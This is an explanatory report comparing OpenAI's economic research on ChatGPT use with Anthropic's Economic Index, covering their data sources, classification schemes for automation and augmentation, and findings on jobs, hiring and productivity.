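# OpenAI's economic research compared with Anthropic's Economic Index

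## What does each company publish, and whose use does it measure?

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, each employ economists who study how people use the company's own products and what that use may mean for work. These economists have evidence that national statistical offices lack, because they can count what customers ask an AI system to do each month without surveying them. Both teams publish figures from these counts, which policymakers, journalists and academic economists use in arguments about automation and employment, partly because little other data exists at that scale.

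Programming is the largest use of Claude in Anthropic's reports but a small share of ChatGPT messages in OpenAI's. This difference may reflect which customers and products each company counts rather than a disagreement about what AI does at work.

### The teams and their output

Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist, leads its Economic Research team and signs its papers as Aaron Chatterji. The team published its first note on productivity in July 2025. OpenAI (2025) also announced then that Chatterji would spend a year working with Jason Furman of Harvard and Michael Strain of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, on ways to measure AI's effect on jobs. Peter McCrory leads Anthropic's economics team.

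The two companies state nearly the same purpose. Anthropic wants to supply reliable data to help workers, employers and policymakers make decisions. In *The "How" and "Why"*, OpenAI's economists explain how they choose their topics, call themselves "a small team within an AI lab" and promise to measure and inform without overclaiming.

Anthropic published first, in February 2025, with its Economic Index, a recurring report on what people use Claude for. By September 2025 the Index also covered business use and broke the figures down by country and US state. That month, OpenAI's team released its main study, *How People Use ChatGPT*, through the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), which circulates economics papers before journals review them. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sorted conversations by topic and found that practical guidance, information seeking and writing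 made up nearly 80% of them. They estimated that about 10% of the world's adults had taken up ChatGPT by July 2025.

Both companies' output grew quickly in 2026. Anthropic's January Index report added five measures that the company calls economic primitives, including task complexity and task success. In February, OpenAI (2026) turned its one-off paper into a public data series, OpenAI Signals, with quarterly updates. Anthropic published further Index reports in March and June. OpenAI published ten reports between May and September, according to *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (Rijo, 2026). The July report, *Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026), examined people who use ChatGPT for tasks that historically belonged to another occupation. OpenAI released version 3.0 of Signals on October 26.

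Anthropic seems not to have published an Index report since June. In mid-November it still listed the Index as last updated on June 26, 2026. The team has meanwhile studied narrower subjects. In October, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) presented a case study of the company itself. For *Working with AI* (Anthropic, 2026), published on November 23, the team interviewed people at 58 companies that use Claude.

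### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Both teams describe work using categories from O*NET, an occupational database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. O*NET breaks each occupation into tasks and groups similar tasks, across occupations, into broader activities. Anthropic's Index matches Claude conversations to individual tasks and then adds the tasks up by occupation. OpenAI uses a broader category, O*NET's Intermediate Work Activities. The data dictionary for OpenAI's first Signals release lists 332 of them, such as "Edit written materials or documents" and "Reconcile financial data".

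The companies measure tasks rather than whole jobs because they can observe tasks in how people use chatbots, such as when someone asks for help reconciling two columns of figures. Measuring tasks also suits a common way of thinking about technology and employment, in which a machine takes over some parts of a job and leaves others alone. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, an interactive model of the US economy in 2030, treats every job as a bundle of tasks. In its example, AI leaves some of a nurse's tasks unchanged, augments some, automates others and creates new ones. O*NET is also practical because economists can link its occupations to official statistics on employment and wages.

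O*NET categories fit chat messages more loosely than the official vocabulary suggests. OpenAI assigns the categories with a classifier, a language model that follows written instructions. One example in those instructions puts the message "french revolution causes" under researching historical or social issues, but a historian or a student might type that. OpenAI partly addresses this by separately classifying whether a message is likely to be part of someone's job. Still, the work activities in Signals, like the occupations in the Index, are inferences from what people typed, not records of their job titles.

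### Whose use the data cover

OpenAI's individual series covers four plans that individuals usually manage themselves: Free, Go, Plus and Pro. *Signals individual data* (2026) excludes enterprise accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and OpenAI warns that the series therefore probably underrepresents business and technical use. A separate series, Enterprise Signals, covers organisations. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026), citing the documentation for version 3.0, reports that OpenAI also excludes people who have deleted their accounts or refused to let the company train on their data.

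Anthropic began similarly, with chats on the Claude.ai website. In September 2025 it added API traffic, which is use of a model through other software and comes mostly from businesses and developers. It later added Cowork, its agent for office work, and Claude Code, its agent for programming. OpenAI has kept its series on individuals narrow and put business customers in a separate one, which makes trends easier to interpret. Anthropic's single, expanding Index gives a fuller picture of work, but a change between two reports may reflect a change in what the company counted.

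*How people are using ChatGPT*, OpenAI's summary of the 2025 paper, gives a sample size of 1.5 million conversations for the whole study. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Study* puts the representative sample at about 1.1 million.

| Data set | Use it covers | Sample | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Index report of February 2025 | Claude.ai chats, Free and Pro plans | about 1 million conversations | December 2024 to January 2025 |
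| Anthropic, Index report of January 2026 | Claude.ai chats and API traffic | about 1 million of each | November 2025 |
| OpenAI, 2025 paper | ChatGPT consumer plans | about 1.1 million conversations | May 2024 to June 2025 |
| OpenAI, Signals v1.0 | ChatGPT consumer plans, adults | 100,000 messages a month | July 2024 to December 2025 |
| OpenAI, Signals v3.0 | ChatGPT consumer plans, adults | 1,000,000 messages a month | July 2024 to September 2026 |

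Signals counts messages while the Index counts conversations, and this difference matters more than the sample sizes. A programmer who sends a chatbot forty messages about one bug in one conversation would add forty to OpenAI's total but only one to Anthropic's.

Neither company's economists read the conversations. Anthropic uses Clio, a system it described in December 2024. Claude summarises each conversation without personal details, then Clio groups similar summaries and discards any group small enough to identify an individual. Analysts see the groups and their sizes. OpenAI removes identifying information from messages and uses classifiers to label what remains. It then adds random noise to the counts before publishing them, a technique called differential privacy. This limits how much anyone could learn about a single message from the published figures. A parameter called epsilon sets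 the limit, and smaller values give stronger protection. OpenAI used an epsilon of 2 in the first release. It has lowered this to 1 for the newest months and withholds any cell with 100 or fewer weighted messages, according to Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*.

Both companies publish data that outsiders can download. *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) includes 24 spreadsheets with shares of messages by topic, country, age group and plan, under a licence that lets anyone reuse and adapt the data with attribution. OpenAI also publishes the classifiers' full instructions. Anthropic has posted data sets with its Index reports, and visitors to the Index site can browse Claude use by US state and occupation. An outside economist can run OpenAI's instructions on other chats. But neither company releases conversations,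 so the economist cannot check whether the classifier labelled OpenAI's own messages correctly.

### Money and data for outside researchers

Both companies pay outside economists for research that goes beyond what their public files allow. Anthropic launched its Economic Futures program in June 2025, with research grants, data and policy symposia. It offered up to $50,000 for an empirical study. In October 2025 it published a set of policy proposals from economists, ranging from retraining subsidies to taxes on AI use. Anthropic says on its team page that it funds "ambitious external research", but it lists no recipients or sums there.

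OpenAI opened its counterpart, the Economic Research Exchange, a year later, on June 8, 2026, to produce "credible, independent evidence" on AI and the economy (OpenAI, 2026). It offers each project a one-time grant of $25,000 and $7,500 a month for a research assistant, so a twelve-month project would receive $115,000 if the assistant stayed throughout (OpenAI, 2026). Researchers get access to approved usage data under a non-disclosure agreement, but never to conversations. They control the design and analysis of their studies, share intermediate findings with OpenAI's team and coordinate publication with the company.

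The first cohort, which OpenAI announced on August 5, has 14 projects. The researchers include Anders Humlum of the University of Chicago and Edward Miguel of the University of California, Berkeley. OpenAI gives no findings yet, and the shortest projects run for two to six months. Three more academics work part-time on OpenAI's own team as economists in residence.

More is publicly known about what OpenAI has funded, while Anthropic's program is older and has already published policy ideas. Economists may find OpenAI's offer of non-public usage data more useful than the grant.

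### How coverage shapes the headlines

Chatterji and colleagues found in 2025 that 4.2% of messages in a sample of consumer ChatGPT chats concerned computer programming. The sample excluded developers who used OpenAI's models through the API or a company account, the people most likely to use AI for code all day. National Review nonetheless contrasted the figure with "all the talk about ChatGPT replacing human coders".

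That omission does not explain the whole gap with Claude. Anthropic's first Index report also covered only consumer chats, and it put 37% of conversations under computer and mathematical occupations. That category is broader than programming, and conversations are not messages, but these differences could not plausibly account for the gap between 4% and 37%. Programmers made up a much larger share of Claude's clientele. Anthropic later added API traffic and Claude Code, which tilted the Index further towards software.

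In OpenAI's newer figures, technical help fell from 13.5% of individual messages in July 2024 to 4.6% in September 2026. This category includes mathematics and data analysis as well as programming, so the 4.6% is not an update of the paper's 4.2%. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) says that Codex is probably drawing technical work away from the chat window, so the fall does not mean that people have stopped using OpenAI's products for code. Codex had more than 5 million weekly users by June 2026, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI touts broadening Codex usage with 5 million weekly active users* (2026). That is far fewer than ChatGPT's 700 million in mid-2025, but they are heavy users of the kind that the individual series leaves out.

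The same exclusion affects the breakdown of work messages. In the United States, the share in O*NET's category of interacting with computers fell from 11.7% to 6.7% in the year to early 2026, while requests for advice rose from 5.5% to 9.0%. Rijo led with the finding that Americans use ChatGPT at work most often to make decisions and solve problems, which account for 21.6% of work messages. That is accurate for people on individual plans but may not hold for American workers who use OpenAI's products through an employer.

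The share of individual messages related to work fell from 51.6% in July 2024 to 32.2% in September 2026. Part of the decline came from new users joining the Free plan, where about three-quarters of messages are unrelated to work, compared with 57.6% on the cheap Go plan. Growth in free accounts therefore lowers the overall work share even if existing users don't change their habits. The number of work messages still rose, because ChatGPT's total traffic grew by far more than the roughly 60% needed to offset the falling share.

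### Two work shares from one company

OpenAI's publications give different figures for the share of messages that are not about work. In the 2025 paper, that share rose from 53% in June 2024 to more than 70% in June 2025. In Signals v3.0, as Rijo points out, it starts at 48.4% in July 2024 and reaches only 67.8% in September 2026, fifteen months after the paper's series ends. The same team produced both and says it used the same classifier instructions.

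OpenAI does not reconcile the two in the data dictionary for the first Signals release, but the dictionary's details rule out some explanations. The privacy noise is much too small to explain the gap of nearly five percentage points between June and July 2024. By the dictionary's formula, it should typically come to a few dozen messages at most in a monthly sample of 100,000, or a few hundredths of a point. Random sampling error adds perhaps a third of a point either way. OpenAI also weights messages so that each day of the month counts in proportion to its traffic, but no weight exceeds 1.5 and the company describes the overall effect as minor.

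The gap could still come from the choice of messages or the model that labels them. Signals covers only accounts with a declared age of at least 18, which may be a narrower group than the paper's. OpenAI has since enlarged the monthly sample, most recently from 300,000 to 1,000,000 messages, and revised the figures for earlier months when it did so. A newer language model could also label borderline messages differently under the same instructions. OpenAI has not said which of these explains the gap. Until it does, the trend within either series is usable, but comparing an earlier figure from the paper with a later one from Signals would understate how far work's share has fallen.

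## Do people hand work over to AI or get help with it?

People do both, and the proportions depend heavily on the product. On Claude.ai in 2025, users handed the task over in 41% to 49% of conversations. ChatGPT users asked for information somewhat more often than for an output, but at work they asked for outputs more often. Businesses and developers using Claude through the API handed tasks over far more often.

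The two companies attach different labels to different units, and much of the apparent disagreement between them starts there.

### How Anthropic labels a conversation

Claude itself labels each conversation, first by matching it to an O*NET task. Anthropic (2026) found more than 3,000 such tasks on Claude.ai in November 2025. The most common was modifying software to correct errors, at 6% of conversations. Claude then assigns the conversation to one of five patterns, which Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) define in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*.

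Two patterns count as automation. In a directive conversation, the user gives Claude a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth. In a feedback loop, the user hands over the task but sends corrections as needed. Three patterns count as augmentation. In learning, the user wants information or an explanation. In task iteration, the user and Claude refine something together. In validation, the user asks for feedback on their own work.

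Anthropic counts feedback loops as automation and task iteration as augmentation, though the difference between them is one of degree. It gives a request to edit an email, followed by "make it more casual", as an example of a feedback loop. If the user had instead worked through several drafts with Claude, the pattern would be task iteration.

Since January 2026, Anthropic has also had Claude answer questions about each transcript to measure the five economic primitives. Task complexity includes an estimate of how long a person would need without AI. Skill level is the years of education a reader would need to understand the prompt and the reply. Purpose is work, coursework or personal. AI autonomy is how much Claude decides on its own, which by June Anthropic was scoring from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). Task success is Claude's own judgement of whether the conversation succeeded, and an employer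 might disagree with it.

AI autonomy and automation are different measures. In June 2026, Anthropic used "translate this document" as its example of a directive request, but also listed translation among the outputs that leave Claude the least autonomy, because the source text largely determines the answer. The two measures can also move independently. Anthropic (2026) found that Claude.ai users gave Claude slightly more autonomy between November 2025 and February 2026, while the augmentation share also rose slightly.

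### How OpenAI labels a message

OpenAI's classifiers label one message at a time, with up to ten earlier messages as context. Each message gets a label for intent, in addition to the labels for work and Intermediate Work Activity. OpenAI defines three kinds of intent: Asking is seeking information or clarification, Doing is wanting ChatGPT to produce an output or perform a task, and Expressing is sharing views or feelings without seeking information or action.

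A single activity label doesn't show whether the person or the AI is performing the activity. In *Working with AI: Measuring the Applicability of Generative AI to Occupations*, a study of Microsoft's Copilot, Tomlinson and colleagues (2025) address this by labeling the user's goal and the AI's action separately. When someone asks for help with a faulty computer, the user's activity is resolving computer problems, while the AI's is advising others on technology. When someone asks for a spellcheck and gets one, both activities are editing. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) applies the same procedure to Microsoft 365 Copilot and counts almost twice as many AI activities per conversation (3.26) as user activities (1.68).

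### Why "Doing" is not "automation"

OpenAI labels a message "Doing" if it asks for an output, while Anthropic labels a conversation automated if the user leaves the work to Claude. Someone who asks for a draft, rewrites half of it and then asks for a new ending has sent two Doing messages, but Anthropic would probably label the conversation "task iteration". The table applies the companies' definitions to five invented cases.

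| Invented case | Anthropic's pattern | Anthropic's group | OpenAI's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request to translate a contract | Directive | Automation | Doing |
| A request for an email, then for a shorter one | Feedback loop | Automation | Doing, twice |
| Eight rounds of joint work on a report | Task iteration | Augmentation | Mostly Doing |
| A question about how bond prices work | Learning | Augmentation | Asking |
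| A request for comments on the user's own essay | Validation | Augmentation | Probably Asking |

Asking therefore falls largely within Anthropic's augmentation group, but Doing includes both augmentation and automation. A high share of Doing is weak evidence of how much of the work people have handed over to AI.

The same behaviour can also produce different figures, all of them correct, depending on whether a study counts conversations or messages and how it classifies them. In a hypothetical set of 100 conversations, 80 consist of a single directive message from the user. In the other 20, the user and the AI revise a document together, and the user sends 12 messages each time. Anthropic, which counts conversations, would put automation at 80%. Counting messages would give 80 automated ones out of 320, or 25%. If every message asked for new or changed text, OpenAI's classifier would label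 all 320, or 100%, as Doing.

### How well the labels match human judgement

OpenAI compared its classifiers' labels with labels from people (Harvard Gazette, 2025). Chatterji and colleagues used 149 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from people who got free access to a chatbot in return for sharing their logs. The human annotators often disagreed with one another, which limits how well any classifier can perform, since there is no settled answer for it to match.

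WildChat is also an unrepresentative test set for ChatGPT. A paper posted on Kiran Garimella's website estimates that it overstates programming by a factor of four to seven compared with a broader sample.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) tested the labels on more ordinary chats. Their study, which has the same title as OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT*, collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 paid participants in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They had GPT-5-mini label conversations using OpenAI's intent instructions, with a modified definition of Expressing, and Anthropic's question about purpose. One of the two researchers then labelled 194 conversations by hand without seeing GPT-5-mini's labels.

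Agreement between the model and the human reader, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.82 for Anthropic's purpose labels but only 0.55 for OpenAI's intent labels. A kappa of 0 means agreement no more often than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. Most of the disagreement involved the Expressing label. When the model chose it, the human reader agreed only 35% of the time, often because the user had included a personal story with an ordinary request. Asking and Doing were labeled more reliably, so the balance between them is less uncertain than the Expressing share. Only one reader checked the labels, which came from a re-implementation, and OpenAI's own system may do better or worse.

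Anthropic has compared how two Claude models classify conversations into its five patterns. Appel and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4 classified 49% of the August 2025 conversations as automation, while the older Sonnet 3.7 classified 45% that way. The comparison shows how much the result depends on the model, but not which model is closer to a human reader. Anthropic also compared its economic primitives with external benchmarks and calls them "directionally accurate", which supports using them for trends more than for exact levels.

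### Claude.ai moves towards automation and back

Three of Anthropic's Index reports trace the change on Claude.ai during 2025. A few percent of conversations fall into neither group.

| Index report | Data from | Automation | Augmentation | Directive alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | December 2024 to January 2025 | 41% | 56% | 27% |
| September 2025 | August 2025 | 49% | 47% | 39% |
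| January 2026 | November 2025 | 45% | 52% | 32% |

The September 2025 report was the first in which automation exceeded augmentation. Appel and colleagues offered two explanations with different consequences for workers. If better models were completing more tasks, people who did those tasks would face a greater risk of displacement. If users were learning to delegate, demand and wages might rise for the workers who adapted best.

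Three months later, augmentation was ahead again, mainly because more users were iterating on tasks. Anthropic suggested that new features, including file creation and memory that persists between chats, had encouraged collaboration. It still thought the underlying trend was towards automation, since automation's share was higher in November than in January.

The evidence is weak for both the rise in automation and its fall in November. The fall was four percentage points, no more than the difference between the figures two Claude models produced when labelling the August data. Using Sonnet 3.7's figure removes about half of the earlier rise, and automation might not have led in August at all, so its two-point lead over augmentation that month deserves little weight. Some increase probably did happen, because Appel and colleagues also found directive use rising with the older classifier and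 across many occupations.

In February 2026, augmentation on Claude.ai rose slightly again because learning and validation each increased a little. Anthropic also found that users who had signed up at least six months earlier iterated more and gave fewer directives than newer users. It acknowledged that this result ran against its 2025 speculation that experienced users might automate more. It could not rule out that early adopters had differed from later users from the start, or that users who got poor results had left.

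Coding has been moving from Claude.ai to the API, and personal use rose from 35% to 42% of Claude.ai conversations between November and February. These changes could raise augmentation's share of Claude.ai conversations even if the same people were delegating more of their work elsewhere.

### Delegation outside the chat window

In August 2025, 77% of API traffic followed an automation pattern, compared with about half of Claude.ai conversations. This is partly because a company's software sends Claude an instruction through the API and collects the result, often with nobody present to discuss it. Office and administrative tasks grew to 13% of API traffic by November, which Anthropic interprets as businesses automating routine work such as email and document processing. Between November and February, the share of API workflows for sales outreach at least doubled, as did the share for trading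 and market monitoring.

Anthropic describes automation in the February API traffic as falling sharply and augmentation as rising only slightly, which implies that more of the records fit neither group. One possible reason is that Claude Code, which had become a large part of this traffic, splits a coding job into many small API calls that the Index labels separately. A programmer could hand over an entire job without the individual calls looking like delegation, so the fall is weak evidence that businesses were handing less work to Claude.

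In its June 2026 report, Anthropic compared autonomy scores for the same types of output across products. Claude had more autonomy in Claude Code than in chat or Cowork for 26 of 31 types. The average difference was 0.37 points on the five-point scale. About two-thirds of that difference came from people delegating more on the same tasks, and the rest came from a different mix of outputs. For blog posts, the median chat or Cowork conversation took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session took a single human prompt.

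Claude Code users choose Anthropic's most capable models far more often, but this does not explain the whole gap. Among sessions that used Sonnet, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher. This is the clearest link either company has found between the product people use and how much they delegate. However, the comparison does not track the same people across products, and someone who opens a programming agent to write a blog post may already have decided to let it do the writing.

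People sometimes handed more work to Claude while staying involved themselves. In conversations matched to the best-paid third of occupations, Claude produced 1.34 times as much per turn as in the lowest-paid third, and users took 1.53 times as many turns. Anthropic interprets this as closer to augmentation than to displacement, provided people stay involved in the most valuable tasks.

### ChatGPT as adviser and as producer

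According to the United Nations University's summary of OpenAI's 2025 paper, Asking made up 49% of messages, Doing 40% and Expressing 11%. Chatterji and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT creates economic value through decision support, especially in knowledge-intensive jobs. Others presented this as a finding about employment. Fuqua School of Business' *How Do 700 Million People Use ChatGPT?* put it under the heading "Advice outweighs automation", and Route Fifty's headline made a stronger claim: *OpenAI researchers see current chatbot use supporting — not replacing — workers* (2025).

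The decision-support interpretation fits ChatGPT use overall better than use at work, where Doing accounted for 56% of messages. Many of those work requests still involved the user's own effort, as about two-thirds of writing requests asked ChatGPT to edit, critique or translate text the user supplied. Asking could also put jobs at risk. A small business owner who asks ChatGPT about a contract may be getting help with a decision but also replacing an hour of a lawyer's time.

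OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (August 2026) reported that people were more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for Doing at work as outside it. The company described "a clear shift" from finding answers to getting things done. But comparing use at work with use outside it can't show a change over time, and the 2025 figures already imply a similar ratio. In those figures, Doing made up 56% of work messages and 40% of all messages, and work accounted for between about 30% and 47% of the total, so Doing must have been roughly 1.7 to 2.2 times as common at work as elsewhere.

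Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found no general move towards Doing in their four countries. Between each person's first three active months and their last three, Doing fell by 3.0 percentage points and Asking by 10.6, while Expressing rose. Their data end in February 2026 and cover many students and gig workers, so a later change among office workers is still possible. OpenAI connects the trend towards Doing to the recent launch of ChatGPT Work.

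The activity labels describe what people used AI for. OpenAI reported that content creation, health-related documentation and information retrieval were among the fastest-growing workplace tasks in early 2026, and that a broader mix of people was using ChatGPT. Use of Claude.ai became more varied over a similar period, with its ten most common tasks falling from 24% to 19% of conversations between November and February. Neither finding shows whether people were delegating the work or getting help with it.

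### Where the differences come from

The largest obstacle to comparing the two companies' figures is that they define their categories differently. When a user and the AI revise work together, OpenAI counts it as Doing, while Anthropic counts it as augmentation. No formula can therefore convert OpenAI's Doing share into Anthropic's automation share, even for the same users on the same day.

The same definitions can produce opposite results for different groups of users. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) applied OpenAI's scheme to 37,845 Australian conversations from WildChat. Most were Doing and most were work-related, whereas in OpenAI's global data Asking was the largest category and work-related use was a minority. WildChat's users came through a free public interface, so they are not typical Australians. Claude's users also differ from typical ChatGPT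 users, and a group with more programmers will probably ask for more outputs whichever definitions are used.

The products also differ, as the comparison between Claude Code and chat shows, and this affects what each company can see. OpenAI's individual series leaves out Codex, where delegation is probably most common, so its Asking share describes only chat use.

Counting conversations instead of messages would probably change OpenAI's main result less than the constructed example might suggest. When Roy Chowdhury and Garimella gave each conversation the label that most of its messages received, Asking was still the most common label in all four countries. The choice could matter more for Anthropic, because directive conversations are short by definition and collaborative ones are long. Weighting conversations by their number of messages would lower Anthropic's automation share, perhaps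 by a lot.

### Whether either scheme can show replacement

Neither OpenAI's research nor Anthropic's Economic Index can show that an AI system replaced a worker. Both record what a person asked for, but replacement also depends on what would have happened otherwise and what the employer did next. An accountant who hands Claude a reconciliation in one directive message is still employed and may use the saved hour for other clients. If the accountant works through every line with Claude instead, the work counts as augmentation, yet the accountant may finish so much more that the firm does not hire a second one.

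Automated API traffic comes closer to showing that AI has replaced a worker, since there may be no worker in the exchange. But a company that generates thousands of sales emails may be automating someone's job or sending emails that nobody would have paid a person to write, and usage logs don't show which. Anthropic accepts this limit in its June report and expects Claude's effect to be visible in "economic aggregates like employment and productivity" as much as in its usage logs.

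## What have the two companies found about jobs and productivity?

Anthropic's economists have looked for higher unemployment in the jobs most exposed to AI and have not found it. They have found signs that employers are hiring fewer young people into those jobs. OpenAI's economists have concentrated on how AI changes the mix of tasks within a job, which is little help in predicting how many jobs there will be. Neither company has measured a rise in national productivity. Anthropic's widely quoted figure of 1.8 percentage points a year is a projection from time saved in chats.

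What AI can do, what workers use it for, and what has happened to employment or output are separate questions, and strong evidence on one can be weak evidence on the others.

### What AI can do: GDPval

OpenAI staff outside Chatterji's team published GDPval, a test of AI on professional work, in September 2025. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations supplied realistic tasks, such as writing a legal brief. Other professionals compared a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. The best model at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert in just under half of the comparisons. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that its GPT-5.2 did so in 70.9%. Much stronger models have come out since, so the top scores today are probably higher.

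GDPval measures only capability. Each task comes with its instructions and files, whereas a lawyer, for example, also has to find out what the client wants and take responsibility for the result. A high score doesn't show that any employer has given the work to AI.

### What workers use it for: task crossover

Chin and Richmond studied ChatGPT use in more than 800,000 work-related messages from US users in eight occupation groups, including engineering, finance, legal and sales. The users had stated their roles when signing up for ChatGPT Business, but the messages came from their individual accounts.

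A classifier matched each message to one of O*NET's detailed work activities, which are narrower than the Intermediate Work Activities in Signals. Chin and Richmond then checked whether that activity belonged to the sender's occupation. It did if O*NET linked it to the occupation directly, or if its description was close enough to that of an activity O*NET did link. They set aside activities common to most of the groups, such as writing emails, as generic.

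Generic work made up 61.5% of messages, tasks from the sender's own occupation 21.8%, and tasks from other occupations 16.8%. Chin and Richmond call this last group task crossover. Their headline figure of 43.5% is crossover's share of messages when generic work is excluded. Both figures are correct, but 16.8% better describes the typical use of ChatGPT at work.

The share of occupation-specific messages that crossed an occupational boundary ranged from 28% to 77%. It was highest in customer experience, followed closely by design. Marketing and engineering tasks spread most widely to other workers. Among users with typical message volumes, crossover was slightly more common in workspaces of two to five seats (18.9%) than in those with more than 100 (16.3%). This may be because people in small firms have no specialist to ask, though Chin and Richmond note that workspace size could reflect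 many other differences.

Chin and Richmond did not measure employment, and they could not see whether anyone used the output, how good it was, how much time it saved or whether a specialist checked it. A marketer who asks ChatGPT for a script may be replacing a request to a developer or trying something that nobody would otherwise have done. The study also has no baseline from before ChatGPT. Salespeople calculated financial data long before 2022, so some crossover probably reflects how loosely O*NET fits real jobs.

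The choice of accounts could also make the sample overstate crossover, if these users do their core work in their Business accounts and miscellaneous tasks in their individual ones.

### What has happened to employment

Anthropic has tried to connect usage to official employment data. In *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), Anthropic's Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory built a measure called observed exposure. They started with theoretical exposure, using a 2023 paper led by OpenAI's Tyna Eloundou that rated whether a language model could at least double the speed of a task. A task counts as covered only if Claude's logs also contain enough work-related use for that task. Fully automated use gets full weight and augmentative use gets half. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by the time workers spend on each.

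Suppose an occupation spends half its time on a task that Claude users fully automate, 30% on one where they work with Claude, and 20% on one that never appears in the logs. Its observed exposure would be 50% plus half of 30%, or 65%.

The gap between the two kinds of exposure is large. In computer and mathematical occupations, language models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, but Claude covered only 33%. Computer programmers had the highest score of any occupation, at 75%. About 30% of workers, including cooks, mechanics and bartenders, had a score of zero.

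Massenkoff and McCrory compared unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers with unemployment among workers with no exposure. They estimated that the gap had grown only slightly since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and the increase was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Their method could detect a rise of about one percentage point relative to the unexposed group, from a base of around 3%. The result therefore rules out a collapse in white-collar employment, but not a smaller rise in unemployment affecting several hundred thousand people.

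They also found that, among people aged 22 to 25, the rate of starting a new job in a highly exposed occupation averaged 14% lower after ChatGPT's release than in 2022, with no such fall for older workers. The estimate is only just statistically significant, and some of the young people may have stayed in their existing jobs, taken different ones or returned to school. A separate study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford, using payroll records, found that employment of the same age group fell by 6% to 16% in exposed occupations. The agreement between the two data sets makes a real slowdown more likely, though neither isolates AI as the cause.

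Slower hiring can also have no effect on the unemployment comparison. A graduate who has never had a job has no previous occupation in the survey, so one who can't find work as a programmer isn't counted as an unemployed programmer.

### Hiring inside Anthropic and its customers

Anthropic's own workforce has changed in a similar direction. Wilmers and colleagues found that by August 2026, AI agents directed by employees logged six hours of work for every hour the employees worked themselves. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that juniors' share of new technical hires fell from 27% to 9% after early 2025, and their share of technical staff fell from 21% to 14%.

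The share of junior staff fell, but the company was growing fast, and technical departments had to grow by only half for the number of junior staff to stay level. 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news report on the study, says the whole company tripled in size within a year. It also reports an internal April survey in which about a third of machine-learning managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI. The survey is more direct evidence of AI's effect on hiring than the falling share, which could partly reflect the company having become able to attract senior people.

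Output also rose, with engineers submitting about five times as many code changes as they had six months earlier. To separate AI's contribution from other changes, the study compared 192 engineers who adopted coding agents with 74 who had not yet. Output rose after adoption, and colleagues deleted or reversed the agents' code no more often than human code. But engineers did not adopt agents at random, a limit acknowledged in the study, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary. An engineer might adopt an agent just before starting a large coding project, when output would have risen anyway. Code changes are also an input to a product, so a fivefold increase in them does not mean that engineers produced five times as much software.

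Anthropic differs from most employers because it makes the tool, its staff know it unusually well, and it can move people into new roles when their tasks disappear. In *Working with AI*, Anthropic studied a wider group of 58 companies. Neely (2026) reports in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* that two-thirds of them said they were hiring less because of AI. Only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. Most of the reduction came from companies that expected to grow without adding staff, and about a third came from leaving roles empty after people resigned. One company cut its planned hiring of document reviewers by more than 90%.

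Anthropic chose these customers for their variety, so the two-thirds figure is not an estimate for American business. Faisal (2026) adds in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* that the cuts affected contractors first, especially offshore ones. US unemployment figures would not include contractors in other countries, so the interviews are consistent with flat unemployment and suggest that the figures might miss the first job losses.

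### What Claude users expect

Anthropic began surveying Claude users in April 2026 and reported the results in June. It linked the answers of about 9,700 people to records of how they used Claude. People with a higher share of automated sessions were more optimistic about AI's effect on all six aspects of work in the survey, including pay, job security and meaning. They were also more likely to think that AI had made their skills more valuable.

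This result would surprise anyone who expects the people who delegate the most to feel the most replaceable. Enthusiasm may lead people to delegate, rather than delegation making them enthusiastic. Anthropic found that the pattern held after it accounted for how long people had used Claude, but length of use is a weak proxy for enthusiasm.

The sample also differs greatly from the general workforce. Women made up 12% of it, and about 30% of respondents worked in computer and mathematical occupations, compared with 4% of US workers. Anthropic excluded people with fewer than five sessions, and people who had stopped using Claude were unlikely to take part.

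One in ten respondents thought they were likely to lose their job within a year, and 38% of those (about 4% of the whole sample) gave AI as a reason. Respondents worried more about others, and over a third put the chance that a junior colleague would lose their job above 60%. These are fears rather than outcomes, but hiring of junior workers has slowed.

### From minutes saved to national productivity

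Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory produced the 1.8-point figure in *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025). They had Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimate how long each task would take a person with and without AI. The average estimated saving was about 80%. They then matched the conversations to O*NET tasks and weighted each task by its share of the national wage bill, which depends on how many people do the job, what they earn and how much of their time the task takes.

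If the whole economy adopts current models over ten years, the weighted savings add up to an extra 1.8 percentage points of labour productivity growth a year, which would roughly double the recent US rate.

In January 2026 Anthropic adjusted its estimate to account for tasks at which Claude fails. The estimate fell to about 1.2 percentage points using success rates from Claude.ai and 1.0 using those from API traffic. Both figures rely on Claude's judgement of its own success and leave out the time people spend checking the work after the chat ends.

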